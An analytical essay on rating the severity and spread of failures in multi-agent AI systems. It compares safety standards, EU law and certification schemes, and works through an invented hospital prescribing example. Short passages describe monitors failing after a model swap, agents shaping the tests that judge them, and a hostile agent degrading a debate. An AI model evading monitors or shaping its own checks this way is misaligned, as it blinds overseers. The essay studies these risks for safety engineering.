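Cascading failure is also an odd entry in a list of risks because it describes how a failure spreads, not how it begins. If an attacker poisons one agent's memory and the false note misleads five others, the event belongs under both memory poisoning and cascading failures. An earlier catalogue, Gradient Institute (2025), has the same problem, with "cascading reliability failures" and "monoculture collapse" among its failure modes. Listing these two separately is still useful because monoculture collapse is a common-cause failure. An analyst who used either catalogue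 for a worksheet would have to record the original fault and its spread in different columns.

### Severity ratings that their authors call illustrative

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate the severity of each of 12 types of failure as "critical" or "high", based on how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether anyone could detect the problem in time. They describe the ratings as their own illustrations, not validated scores.

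The four criteria are sensible, and the first is close to reach, but each rating combines all four in one letter. "Critical" could mean irreversible harm to one person or a recoverable nuisance for a million, and these need different safeguards. Some of the ratings are also hard to explain. An agent that sends spam to get more replies is rated critical, while one that deletes active files because their names contain "old" is rated only high, even though the deletion seems harder to reverse if there is no backup.

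Syed and colleagues also sort deployments into four tiers, from critical (irreversible harm) to low (easily verified). The examples for each tier are mostly kinds of work. "Legal systems" are critical and "research assistance" is moderate, so an agent that does research for a judge could fit either tier. Aviation avoids this problem by classifying what happens when a function fails. Under that method, the research agent might have one critical failure condition, such as inventing a precedent that nobody checks, and twenty harmless ones.

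A few schemes classify failures primarily by reach. *Governing AI Agents* uses five levels: individual harm, business disruption, societal impact, national security risks and geopolitical instability. It describes failures as cascading from one level to the next, so it covers both reach and escalation, but it doesn't specify how quickly failures move between levels. A bank would need to know whether its agents might take ten seconds or a month to spread one customer's problem to all its customers.

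| Catalogue | Sorts failures by | Severity | Growth | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Cause and stage of the work | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Safety or security, new or existing | Effects described, not ranked | No | No |
| OWASP | Type of weakness | Not in the list itself | In the definition of ASI08, with no scale | In the definition of ASI08, with no scale |
| Syed and colleagues | Aspect of trust | Two ratings, as illustrations | No | Part of the severity rating |
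| *Governing AI Agents* | Who suffers the harm | Partly | As steps, without times | Five levels |

### Learned parts in aircraft, cars and factories

The established safety industries keep their existing severity classes and add rules for parts that learn from data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed formal rules in November 2025. A failure condition gets the same class whether a valve or a neural network causes it. EASA also rates how much authority the AI has. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person as a team, and at level 3 it acts with little or no supervision. The guidance covers levels 1 and 2. EASA asks developers for *learning assurance*, evidence that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly and that the trained model performs as intended on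 data it has not seen. Developers also have to freeze the model before approval.

Few language-model agents would fit those limits. Most current models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and the 2024 guidance leaves that method for later. Agents also often act without anyone watching.

A joint committee of two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been writing a detailed process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It was still a draft at the start of 2026. The first edition is for models that stop learning before they enter service.

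ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in cars. It works alongside ISO 26262, which still provides the severity rating, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the data, for analysing what could make the model's output inadequate, and for monitoring after the car is on the road.

None of these documents has a class for errors that pass between two learned components. They largely leave such errors to the ordinary analysis of the whole system. Suppose one network in a car recognises objects and another plans the route. The first occasionally reports a drifting plastic bag as a child, and the second brakes hard for children. Each may meet its own target, yet the car stops dead on a motorway. ISO 26262's barriers against interference don't catch this problem, because the message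 arrives on time and undamaged. A careful analyst could still find it by tracing a false detection through the planner, and a manufacturer could test for it with a few thousand false detections. This is manageable with two networks and a fixed message format, but agents that exchange free text have far more possible messages to trace.

In factories, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that contains advice on AI and functional safety but no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety methods apply to it. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs extra methods that engineers can identify, and no adequate methods are known yet for Class III. A large language model in charge of a safety function would probably be in Class III.

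The report also sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function. The most demanding use is an AI that makes decisions inside the safety function. The least demanding is an AI that cannot influence the function at all, and placing a system in that category depends on a claim that the AI is contained.

The category just above it covers AI that sits outside the safety function but changes how often the plant needs that function. The boiler trip in the SIL example, which fails once in 2,000 demands, is good enough only if the pressure rises out of control no more than once in ten years. If the owner installs an AI system that saves fuel by running the boiler closer to its limit, the pressure might get out of control once a year. The trip would be as reliable as before, but the boiler would burst once in 2,000 years, ten times as often as the owner can tolerate. A group of agents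 could do the same to a human reviewer by sending ten times as many urgent requests.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. Unlike a technical report, a specification can contain requirements that an assessor can check a product against.

### What European law counts as serious

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines failures that have happened separately from those that could happen. It defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

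The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't distinguish degrees of severity, so one death and 300 deaths both qualify. But the reporting deadlines roughly rank incidents. A provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and only two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which involves people in several member states. A power cut that harms nobody can have a shorter deadline than a death, apparently because of how many people it reaches and how fast.

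The Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, rights or society, and must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Of all the laws and standards here, this definition comes closest to making reach an explicit criterion. The Act also sets a threshold for reach, presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. Separately, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

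The value chain runs from the model's developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers. The definition therefore fits a common-cause failure, such as a flaw that 10,000 companies inherit from one supplier. It fits less well when one agent misleads another inside a single company, because that can happen with models far below either threshold.

Most of the Act's detailed safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies by purpose. These include AI that sorts job applications or decides who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people "or other systems". If the system keeps learning, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become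 later inputs. The Act doesn't set a test or a pass mark for these requirements about interaction.

The repair chain's agents could put 4,000 sets of recalled brake pads on the road, but the Act's high-risk duties might never have applied to them because buying car parts is not on its list of high-risk purposes. Classifying by purpose is quick to apply, but lawmakers must guess in advance which purposes can lead to serious harm.

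As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk purposes and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The supporting technical standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that separates AI incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it plausibly could. One entry, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), covers research on agents that interact without human oversight. Its AI-generated summary mentions system destruction, cyberattacks and exhausted resources. Recording near misses and warnings is useful, but the two labels don't rank them.

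### What the certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the general standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, choose controls, and keep checking that they work. An independent body can certify the organisation. As with ISO/IEC 27001, certification covers how the organisation manages these risks, so customers of a certified repair chain wouldn't know how often its agents place orders like the one for brake pads.

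AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is more specific to AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An auditor examines the applicant's controls, and testers try to make its agent fail, for example by leaking data or calling the wrong tool. The certificate lasts a year, with tests every quarter. Each company defines its own taxonomy of risks, so two certified companies may put the same failure in different classes.

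Insurers have good reason to care about reach. Premiums can cover the losses if 200 clients each lose $1 million at different times over ten years. But if one faulty model update costs each of them $1 million on the same afternoon, the insurer owes $200 million at once and may not have it. So insurers may measure common-cause failures among AI agents before regulators do.

| Document | Who makes the finding | What it covers |
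|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity | Usually the provider itself | One high-risk system, used for its stated purpose |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An independent certification body | How an organisation manages its AI |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An independent auditor, partly from tests | One company's agent product and the controls around it |

The EU declaration is a certificate only in a loose sense, because for most high-risk uses the provider checks its own system. None of the three covers a team of agents from several companies as a whole.

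### Hazard levels for the largest models

The companies that train the largest models already classify them by capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that they all set capability thresholds, at which a model would pose severe risks without added safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on such thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies the same four risks.

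A framework that follows the structure of such a code may still have tiers that are not strict enough. METR (2025) published an example framework for companies to adapt, based mainly on the EU code, but said it did not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy document that names no author, proposes that government bodies, rather than AI companies, set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. The document models its scheme on the Department of Energy's hazard categories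 for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) biosafety levels for laboratories.

The case for a common scale is fairly strong. When each developer sets its own thresholds, a model can exceed one company's threshold but not another's, and a developer under commercial pressure can change its own. A shared scale would also let a regulator reserve its strictest requirements for the few most dangerous models. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Such rules are expensive, and someone has to decide which models they apply to.

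The nuclear comparison is weaker on measurement. Different laboratories can weigh the same plutonium and get the same answer, but testers can only measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack by trying to draw it out, and a failed attempt may mean that they used the wrong prompt. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing. A model can also become more dangerous after its classification, when a customer connects it to new tools.

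A facility that doubles its plutonium may move to a higher hazard category, but a model's hazard level would be the same whether one copy is running or 10,000 are working together. Unless the agencies add a rule about how many copies are running and how they are connected, the scale would leave out the hazards that come from agents interacting.

Biosafety levels would be a better template because they depend on how a disease spreads and whether doctors can treat it, as well as how severe it is. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, while many people recover from tuberculosis. But laboratories can handle routine blood samples containing HIV at level 2 and need level 3 to grow tuberculosis bacteria, mainly because tuberculosis spreads through the air. A similar scale for agents would give a higher level to errors that other agents readily copy and a lower level to errors that an operator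 can easily correct.

The proposal would have the agencies test the levels against real incidents. This is worth doing, but the incidents so far are mostly useful for checking the lower levels. If no AI system has yet caused a mass-casualty event, the agencies have no incident to test the top level against, and a good fit at the lower levels is little evidence that the top level is sound.

Some US proposals and laws use a threshold of harm instead of a scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses similar figures to define catastrophic risk, and counts only harm from a single incident. That condition matters for agents. If a shared flaw made shopping agents overpay by $200 for each of 10 million customers over a year, the total would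 be $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 10 million small ones.

Congress had three bills on frontier AI before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This would be close to aviation certification, where an authority decides in advance. But the approval would cover the model, so the repair chain could build its purchasing team from approved models without anyone having to examine what the agents do when one of them ignores a recall.

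## A worked classification of a hospital deployment of agents

Hospitals make a good worked example because they already analyse failures in advance and because one wrong dose can kill. The hospital group in this example is invented, and its classes and pass marks are illustrations, not any authority's scheme. The group runs 12 hospitals, each of which discharges 50 patients a day. In every hospital, five AI agents prepare the prescriptions that patients take home:

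- a records agent extracts each patient's weight, test results and current drugs;
- a medicines agent proposes which drugs to continue;
- a dosing agent calculates the doses;
- a writing agent drafts the prescription;
- a checking agent compares the draft with the record before a doctor signs it.

All 60 agents use the same model. The agents in each hospital also share a memory, where they save notes about local practice. One organisation controls every agent, so it has the authority to stop them all at once. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement "singular governance".

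### Three ways to double a dose

Suppose three failures can each send someone home with about twice the right dose of a blood thinner:

- The records agent misreads one patient's record and turns "once a day" into "twice a day".
- An agent in one hospital saves a note that the ward's scales show kilograms. They actually show pounds, so the dosing agent multiplies some patients' doses by 2.2.
- A model update changes how the agents in all 12 hospitals round, so half a tablet becomes a whole one.

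The worst credible effect of each of these failures is a fatal bleed, so severity alone can't separate them. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) reports the same problem at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which adapted FMEA for its hospitals. Staff who used the standard industrial scale kept arriving at the top severity score of 10, because a patient is likely to be hurt whenever a health care process fails. The risk tiers from Syed and colleagues have the same drawback, since they put all of healthcare in the top tier.

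The failures differ much more in how many patients get a wrong dose before somebody stops the fault:

patients exposed = discharges per day × share affected × days to detect and stop

Suppose the wrong conversion and the rounding change each affect 5 per cent of discharges wherever they are present, and the group takes two days to detect and stop either one. The misread record reaches one patient, the wrong conversion reaches 50 × 0.05 × 2 = 5, and the rounding change reaches 600 × 0.05 × 2 = 60.

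| Failure | Severity for one patient | Growth | Reach | Patients exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread record | Death | None | One patient | 1 |
| Wrong conversion | Death | 2.5 new patients a day | One hospital | 5 |
| Rounding change | Death | 30 new patients a day | All 12 hospitals | 60 |

The group could combine these ratings into one class with a lookup table, in which A is the strictest class:

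| Worst effect on one patient | 1 patient exposed | 2 to 19 | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent harm | C | B | A |
| Harm that needs treatment | D | C | B |
| Inconvenience or an extra check-up | D | D | C |

The misread record is in class C, the wrong conversion is in class B and the rounding change is in class A, even though a patient given the wrong dose could not tell which failure caused it.

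The limit of 20 patients is arbitrary. A real group might base it on how many patients its staff could trace and phone in a day. With a limit of 100, the rounding change would drop to class B.

Growth already affects the class, because a fault that reaches 30 new patients a day reaches 60 in two days. Separate points for growth would count it twice. The rate is still worth recording because it shows how fast the group has to act. The rounding change reaches 20 patients in 16 hours, but the group needs 48 hours to stop it, so the ratio of time available to time needed is 0.33. The wrong conversion would take eight days to reach 20 patients, so its ratio is 4.

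Existing hospital scales also account for the number of patients affected, but only coarsely. In the risk matrix from the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, one death is "Major" and multiple deaths are "Catastrophic". More than one death is credible whether 5 or 60 patients get a double dose, so both faults would be Catastrophic. The VA scale raises a longer hospital stay from "Moderate" to "Major" once it affects three patients, so 5 and 60 patients again get the same rating. A matrix from Northern Ireland's Business Services Organisation (2026) ranks an event that affects a "small number" of patients below one that affects a "large number". That could separate the two faults, but analysts may disagree about what counts as a large number.

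### How soon would anyone notice?

The assumption of two days may be optimistic. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, the staff who ran the clinical software said they depended on clinicians to report such errors. One said, "you don't have anything that can alert you".

A real case in South Australia resembled the wrong conversion. SBS's *Disturbing failures in SA chemo bungle* reports that a typing error in a treatment protocol led two Adelaide hospitals to give 10 leukaemia patients too little chemotherapy between June 2014 and January 2015. After a senior doctor noticed, nearly a month passed before anyone filed an incident report. The error reached only a few people because few needed the treatment. If the invented group took seven months to find its wrong conversion, about 525 patients would get a wrong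 dose, and the failure would have been in class A since the eighth day.

Another fault in the same state became known in May 2021. The prescribing system sometimes repeated the last digit of a dose, so 17 milligrams became 177. ABC News' *Health boss unsure how many patients impacted by dosage bungle* reports that officials did not know how long this had gone unnoticed. The health minister told the Parliament of South Australia (2021) that it affected five hospitals and that he knew of no harm to patients. With neither a start date nor a count of wrong doses, nobody could have applied the exposure formula, even afterwards.

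Faster detection would help the invented group a great deal, but the benefit depends on the time of day. The following table rounds exposure to the nearest whole patient, with a minimum of one, before assigning the class:

| Assumption | Wrong conversion | Rounding change |
|---|---|---|
| Two days to stop the fault | 5 patients, class B | 60 patients, class A |
| Six hours, with discharges spread over 24 hours | 1 patient, class C | 8 patients, class B |
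| Six hours, with all discharges in an eight-hour day | 2 patients, class B | 23 patients, class A |
| Nine days | 23 patients, class A | 270 patients, class A |

Patients mostly go home during the day. If all 50 leave within eight hours, a fault that starts in the morning and is stopped within six hours can still affect three-quarters of the day's discharges, and neither class changes. Stopping it within six hours would lower both classes if discharges were spread evenly over day and night. The group should therefore use the busiest six hours, not an average.

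The formula also uses the same detection time for both faults, which is unlikely to be right if detection depends on reports. Suppose one wrong dose in ten leads a pharmacist or patient to complain. On average, the first complaint comes with the tenth wrong dose, after four days in the single hospital but eight hours across the group. If staff need another day to trace and stop the fault, the totals are about 13 and 40 patients instead of 5 and 60. The classes stay the same, but the gap between the totals is much smaller.

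This works for the rounding change only if someone looks at complaints from all 12 hospitals. Otherwise, the hospital that gets the first complaint may assume the problem is local and correct only its own prescriptions.

A slower rollout would be more dependable than faster detection. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure. If the group gave each update to one hospital for the first two days and found the rounding change within those two days, only 5 patients would get a wrong dose, and the failure would drop to class B. If detection took four days, the update would run in all the hospitals for the last two and expose 65 patients. The trial stage therefore has to last at least as long as detection takes.

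### A second model as checker

The group could also run its checking agent on a different model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well this might work. It took correct runs of agents in a simulated patient-record system, planted one error in a copy of each run, and had six models judge both versions. A rule-based program also checked the runs.

| Planted error | Caught by one model, on average | Caught by a majority of six | Caught by the rule-based program |
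|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All eight types tested | 84% | 87% | 71% |

Using more models helped little because they tended to miss the same errors. For values that contradicted the record, the majority vote did worse than the average single model. The rule-based program and the majority vote together caught 97 per cent of all errors because each caught many that the other missed.

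The 99 per cent figure is for a different kind of error from the wrong conversion. In Ghafouri's unit errors, a number kept its value while its unit changed, for example from milliequivalents to milligrams. In the invented case, the prescription has the right units and a plausible dose, and only the patient's weight is wrong. That is closer to a value that contradicts the record, which the models caught about half the time. Applying the 99 per cent figure would understate the exposure, cutting it from 5 patients to almost none.

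With a 49 per cent catch rate, average exposure falls to about 3 patients for the wrong conversion and 31 for the rounding change, so neither class changes. Even these figures may be too low, because they assume that the checker has a separate chance of catching each patient's error. All the patients have the same kind of error, and a checker that overlooks the new rounding once may overlook it every time. The group should therefore classify the rounding failure as if all 60 wrong doses got through.

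A checker that catches only some errors can still reveal that something has changed. One of the two best models in the study raised false alarms on 3 per cent of correct runs, which would be 18 a day across the 12 hospitals. If the checker also caught half of the wrong doses from the rounding change, the total would rise to about 32 a day. Someone tracking the count could notice this within a day. In a single hospital, the same errors would raise the count from about 1.5 to 2.7 a day, which is easy to mistake for chance.

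The checker's performance depends as much on what information it is given as on which model it uses. When the models were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of correct runs and could not tell them from faulty ones. To do that, they needed the actual responses from the record system. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered their detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. A model tuned for medicine missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none. These were fairly small open models, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better, but the group would have to test its own checker.

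### What would pass

England has safety standards for health software, but the current versions date from 2018. They do not adequately address AI, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and its focus groups listed "complex system interactions" among the gaps. For the invented group, a certifier might require the following:

| Test | Classes | What would pass |
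|---|---|---|
| Injected errors: plant 300 wrong values at each of the five agents | A, B and C | No wrong dose reaches the doctor |
| Retesting after changes: rerun 180 past discharges before every update | A, B and C | No unexplained change in any dose |
| Onward adoption: plant a false note in one hospital's memory in 300 test runs | A and B | No agent in another hospital uses the note or a copy of it |
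| Timed stop: plant a false note without warning staff, in ten drills with test patients | A and B | Staff stop the fault within two days every time and list every patient affected |
| Shared causes: break each thing the agents share, one at a time | A | At least one check still blocks the wrong dose |

Class D failures would need only ordinary quality checks.

With 300 clean runs, the 3/n formula puts the share of planted errors that get through below 1 in 100. Suppose the records agent misreads one record in 100. The group's 219,000 discharges a year would then include 219 wrong doses if one in ten of these errors gets through, but fewer than 22 if fewer than one in 100 does. A checker like the ones Ghafouri tested would miss about half of the planted misreadings, so the group would fail the test and probably have to add a program that compares each dose with the original record.

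The natural error rate could also be much higher than one in 100. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a team of agents that advised on stroke treatment had an average hallucination rate of 20.6 per cent, compared with 33.6 per cent for a single model. Not every hallucination would change a dose, but the group would need to measure its own rate.

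Testers should plant faults in the tools as well as in the agents' text, and check the final record instead of relying on an agent's report that it has finished. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested clinical agents with faulty tools, such as a record system that saved an order but returned a time-out error. When one model simply retried after the error, it created duplicate entries in 51 of 60 tests. A duplicate prescription would be a fourth way to double a dose.

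Zhan and colleagues also built a guard that checked what the tools returned. On tasks that the agents could do without faults, it raised the rate of safe success for all nine model configurations. But it made unsafe changes to the record more common in some configurations, in one case from 125 to 174 out of 202 tests. A certifier should therefore count wrong doses separately from completed tasks.

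The retest can be small. To reach 20 patients in two days, a fault must affect 20 of the group's 1,200 discharges, or 1.7 per cent. By the 3/n formula, rerunning 180 cases without error rules out a fault that common with 95 per cent confidence. The rounding change affects 5 per cent of discharges, so rerunning 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. The failure in the strictest class therefore takes the least testing to find in advance, provided that the group controls when updates arrive and the old cases resemble the new ones.

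The test of onward adoption checks whether a false note stays in its own hospital. Each hospital has only five agents, so a reproduction number would add little, and the testers can instead record which agents use the note and where copies go. If one copy reached a memory shared by all 12 hospitals, the wrong conversion could expose as many patients as the rounding change.

The class depends on the two-day assumption, which the timed stop test supports. Until the group passes the test, a cautious certifier would put the wrong conversion in class A. Ten successful drills are still fairly weak evidence, because a group that missed the deadline a quarter of the time would have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten.

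Stopping the agents is only part of the test. Staff also have to work out which prescriptions the fault affected, because patients who have already gone home will keep taking the wrong dose. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a hazard analysis of an AI tool for safety engineers, identifies two relevant hazards: a model call that nobody logs, and outputs attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing. Either could leave the hospital unable to find some of the 60 patients. Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, argues that clinical teams should own the version records, audit trails and means of rolling back a change. A pharmacist who noticed the wrong doses could then go back to the old version without waiting for the supplier.

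The test of shared causes is the hardest to design, because a fault can disable both a task and its safeguard. Epic's *In a Specific Scenario Involving Multiple Order Modifications* (2024) warned hospitals that staff could sign a weight-based order with no calculated dose. The missing dose also made the dose-checking warnings unavailable when staff gave the drug. The group would have to confirm that its own dose check raises an alarm when the dose is missing.

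The list of shared parts may also be incomplete. The repeated digits in South Australia apparently came from a known keystroke error in Microsoft's RemoteApp feature (McDonald, 2021, *Microsoft RemoteApp pinged for causing dosage duplication error in SA EMR*). An analyst who examined only the prescribing software would probably have missed it. Comparing the dose an agent sends with the dose the pharmacy receives would catch such a fault even if nobody knew its cause.

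If the rounding change can still get past every check, the deployment should not pass, however many other tests succeed. As in aviation, the group would have to change the design so that one bad update could not cause a class A failure.

### One score or three ratings

Class letters leave out how often each failure happens. Suppose the misread record causes 219 wrong doses a year, a wrong conversion happens once a year, and a faulty update once every three years. The VA and NHS scores combine severity with likelihood, and they give a very different order from the classes. The NHS scores assume likelihoods of "very high", "medium" and "low" respectively:

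| Failure | Average wrong doses a year | VA score, out of 16 | NHS score, out of 5 | Class in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread record | 219 | 16 | 5 | C |
| Wrong conversion | 5 | 12 | 4 | B |
| Rounding change | 20 | 8 | 4 | A |

Ranking the failures by VA score exactly reverses their order by class. The misread record scores highest, which is right if the aim is to reduce the total number of wrong doses. But the wrong conversion scores higher than the rounding change, even though the rounding change harms four times as many patients a year, because any patient's death is Catastrophic on the VA's scale, regardless of how many die. A manager who saw only the scores would also have no reason to introduce updates one hospital at a time.

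The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* presents this score as a replacement for the risk priority number because staff read it from a table. But each entry in the table is the product of two ranks from 1 to 4, so the score has the same flaw. The VA partly corrects for this with a decision tree. A low-scoring hazard still needs action if a failure at that step alone could make the whole process fail, no effective control exists and the problem is not obvious.

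The class letters would also mislead a manager, because the misread record causes the most wrong doses but falls in class C, which requires the least evidence of the three. The group would need to limit the rate of wrong doses as well as assign a class, as aviation regulators do when they set a maximum probability for each severity class.

Separate ratings for severity, growth and reach keep details that a combined score loses. Besides the chemotherapy error, South Australia had a record-system fault that miscalculated the due dates of more than 1,700 pregnant women, according to The Week's *Need medicine in hospital* (2024). Officials had found no harm in the roughly 850 records reviewed when The Medical Republic published *SA medical record bungle may have prompted premature inductions*. A score that multiplied severity by reach could rate this fault the same as the one that left 10 leukaemia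 patients without enough chemotherapy. But the due-date fault required a quick way to search and correct many records, while a second person checking the new protocol might have prevented the chemotherapy error.

Three ratings have a drawback too, because they don't rank the failures. If one supplier's agents cause faults that spread quickly within a single hospital, and another's cause faults that spread slowly through all 12, the ratings alone don't show which system is safer. A hospital group would do best to keep the three ratings and the failure rate on the worksheet, and use the class only to decide how much evidence to require.

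## Where the method breaks: open boundaries, changing models and coordinated agents

In the hospital example, we assumed that one organisation controlled all 60 agents and decided when updates arrived, that somebody had already thought of the three failures, and that no agent was trying to get past a check. Aircraft certification relies on similar assumptions, but many deployments of AI agents will break at least one of them.

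### Who could hold the certificate

A certificate needs a holder who can keep the system as the authority approved it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. The tightest is singular governance, as in the hospital group. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents in a shared environment and follow agreed rules. In *open environments*, agents deal with strangers and no authority governs them all. These tiers suggest who could hold a certificate:

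| Tier | Example | Possible holder | What the certificate could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A hospital group's prescribing agents | The hospital group | All the agents together |
| Federated | Buyers' and sellers' agents in one marketplace | The marketplace operator, with each participant responsible for its own agents | The shared rules and software, and the agents' interactions if everyone tests together |
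| Open | An agent that answers questions from anyone on the internet | The organisation that runs the agent | The most harm that this one agent can do, whatever strangers send it |

The boundary can move even if the holder does nothing. Suppose a shop certifies its customer-service agents for conversations with people, and then a customer sends an AI assistant to argue about a refund. The shop's system now includes an agent that the shop doesn't govern. This could matter a great deal if that agent is hostile. In research that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

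The best reply is that aviation already works across boundaries. Reid and colleagues point out that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet is routine because both countries follow a shared international framework. So certification doesn't require a single owner. But an authority can certify each aircraft more or less by itself because air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, whereas agents in a marketplace are there to interact. If a buyer's agent takes "deadline" to mean the day goods arrive and a seller's agent takes it to mean the day they leave the warehouse, both can pass their own tests and the order will still be late.

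Somebody therefore has to test the agents together, and no participant can do this alone because it can't inspect the others' agents. A marketplace operator could provide a test environment and make joint tests a condition of entry. It would need to run them often, because if ten companies each update their agents once a month, the combined system changes every three days on average. A company could instead build stand-ins for the other companies' agents, but the results would depend on how well it guessed their behaviour.

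In an open environment, a certificate could still cover a narrow agent. If an agent can only use a product catalogue to answer questions, and can't spend money or read customer records, the worst it can do is give a wrong or offensive answer. The certificate holder can test that limit without knowing who will contact the agent. The limit no longer holds if the agent can connect to new services whenever a stranger suggests one.

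A fixed boundary is therefore realistic inside an organisation that excludes outside agents, and in a marketplace whose operator can require joint tests and suspend participants. In open settings, it is realistic only for agents with very few permissions.

### When the certified system changes

Aircraft change after certification too, and the rules require more new evidence for larger changes. Under 14 CFR 21.93, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A change is significant under 14 CFR 21.101 if, among other things, it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The manufacturer then usually has to meet the current rules instead of the ones in force when the FAA first certified the aircraft. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have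 to investigate nearly everything again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

This system works because engineers can usually tell what a change affects. New seats affect an aircraft's weight, its evacuation routes and how it burns, but not its engines. Nobody can separate the parts of a language model's behavior that an update affects from the parts it doesn't. An update that improves an agent's arithmetic may also change how it words its messages and how readily it accepts other agents' claims. By aviation's standard, almost any new model would be a significant change.

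A new model also weakens the evidence that the safeguards around it work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One hazard it describes is a "model swap discontinuity", in which the company upgrades the agent overnight but keeps a monitor tuned to the old model. The monitor works as before, but nobody knows how much of the new agent's misbehaviour it would catch.

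Tools and memory can change without any update to the model. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the share of tools published for agents that show signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. An agent that picks its tools from a public directory may well depend on software that another agent wrote recently. Memory changes every time an agent saves a note, and shared files can have a similar effect. In the coding example, agents read code that earlier agents wrote, including the tests meant to catch their mistakes, so a bias in the model can gradually become part of the standard for judging its work.

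Regulators can approve a plan for future changes along with the system. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI, under guidance it finalised in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider set out in its first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

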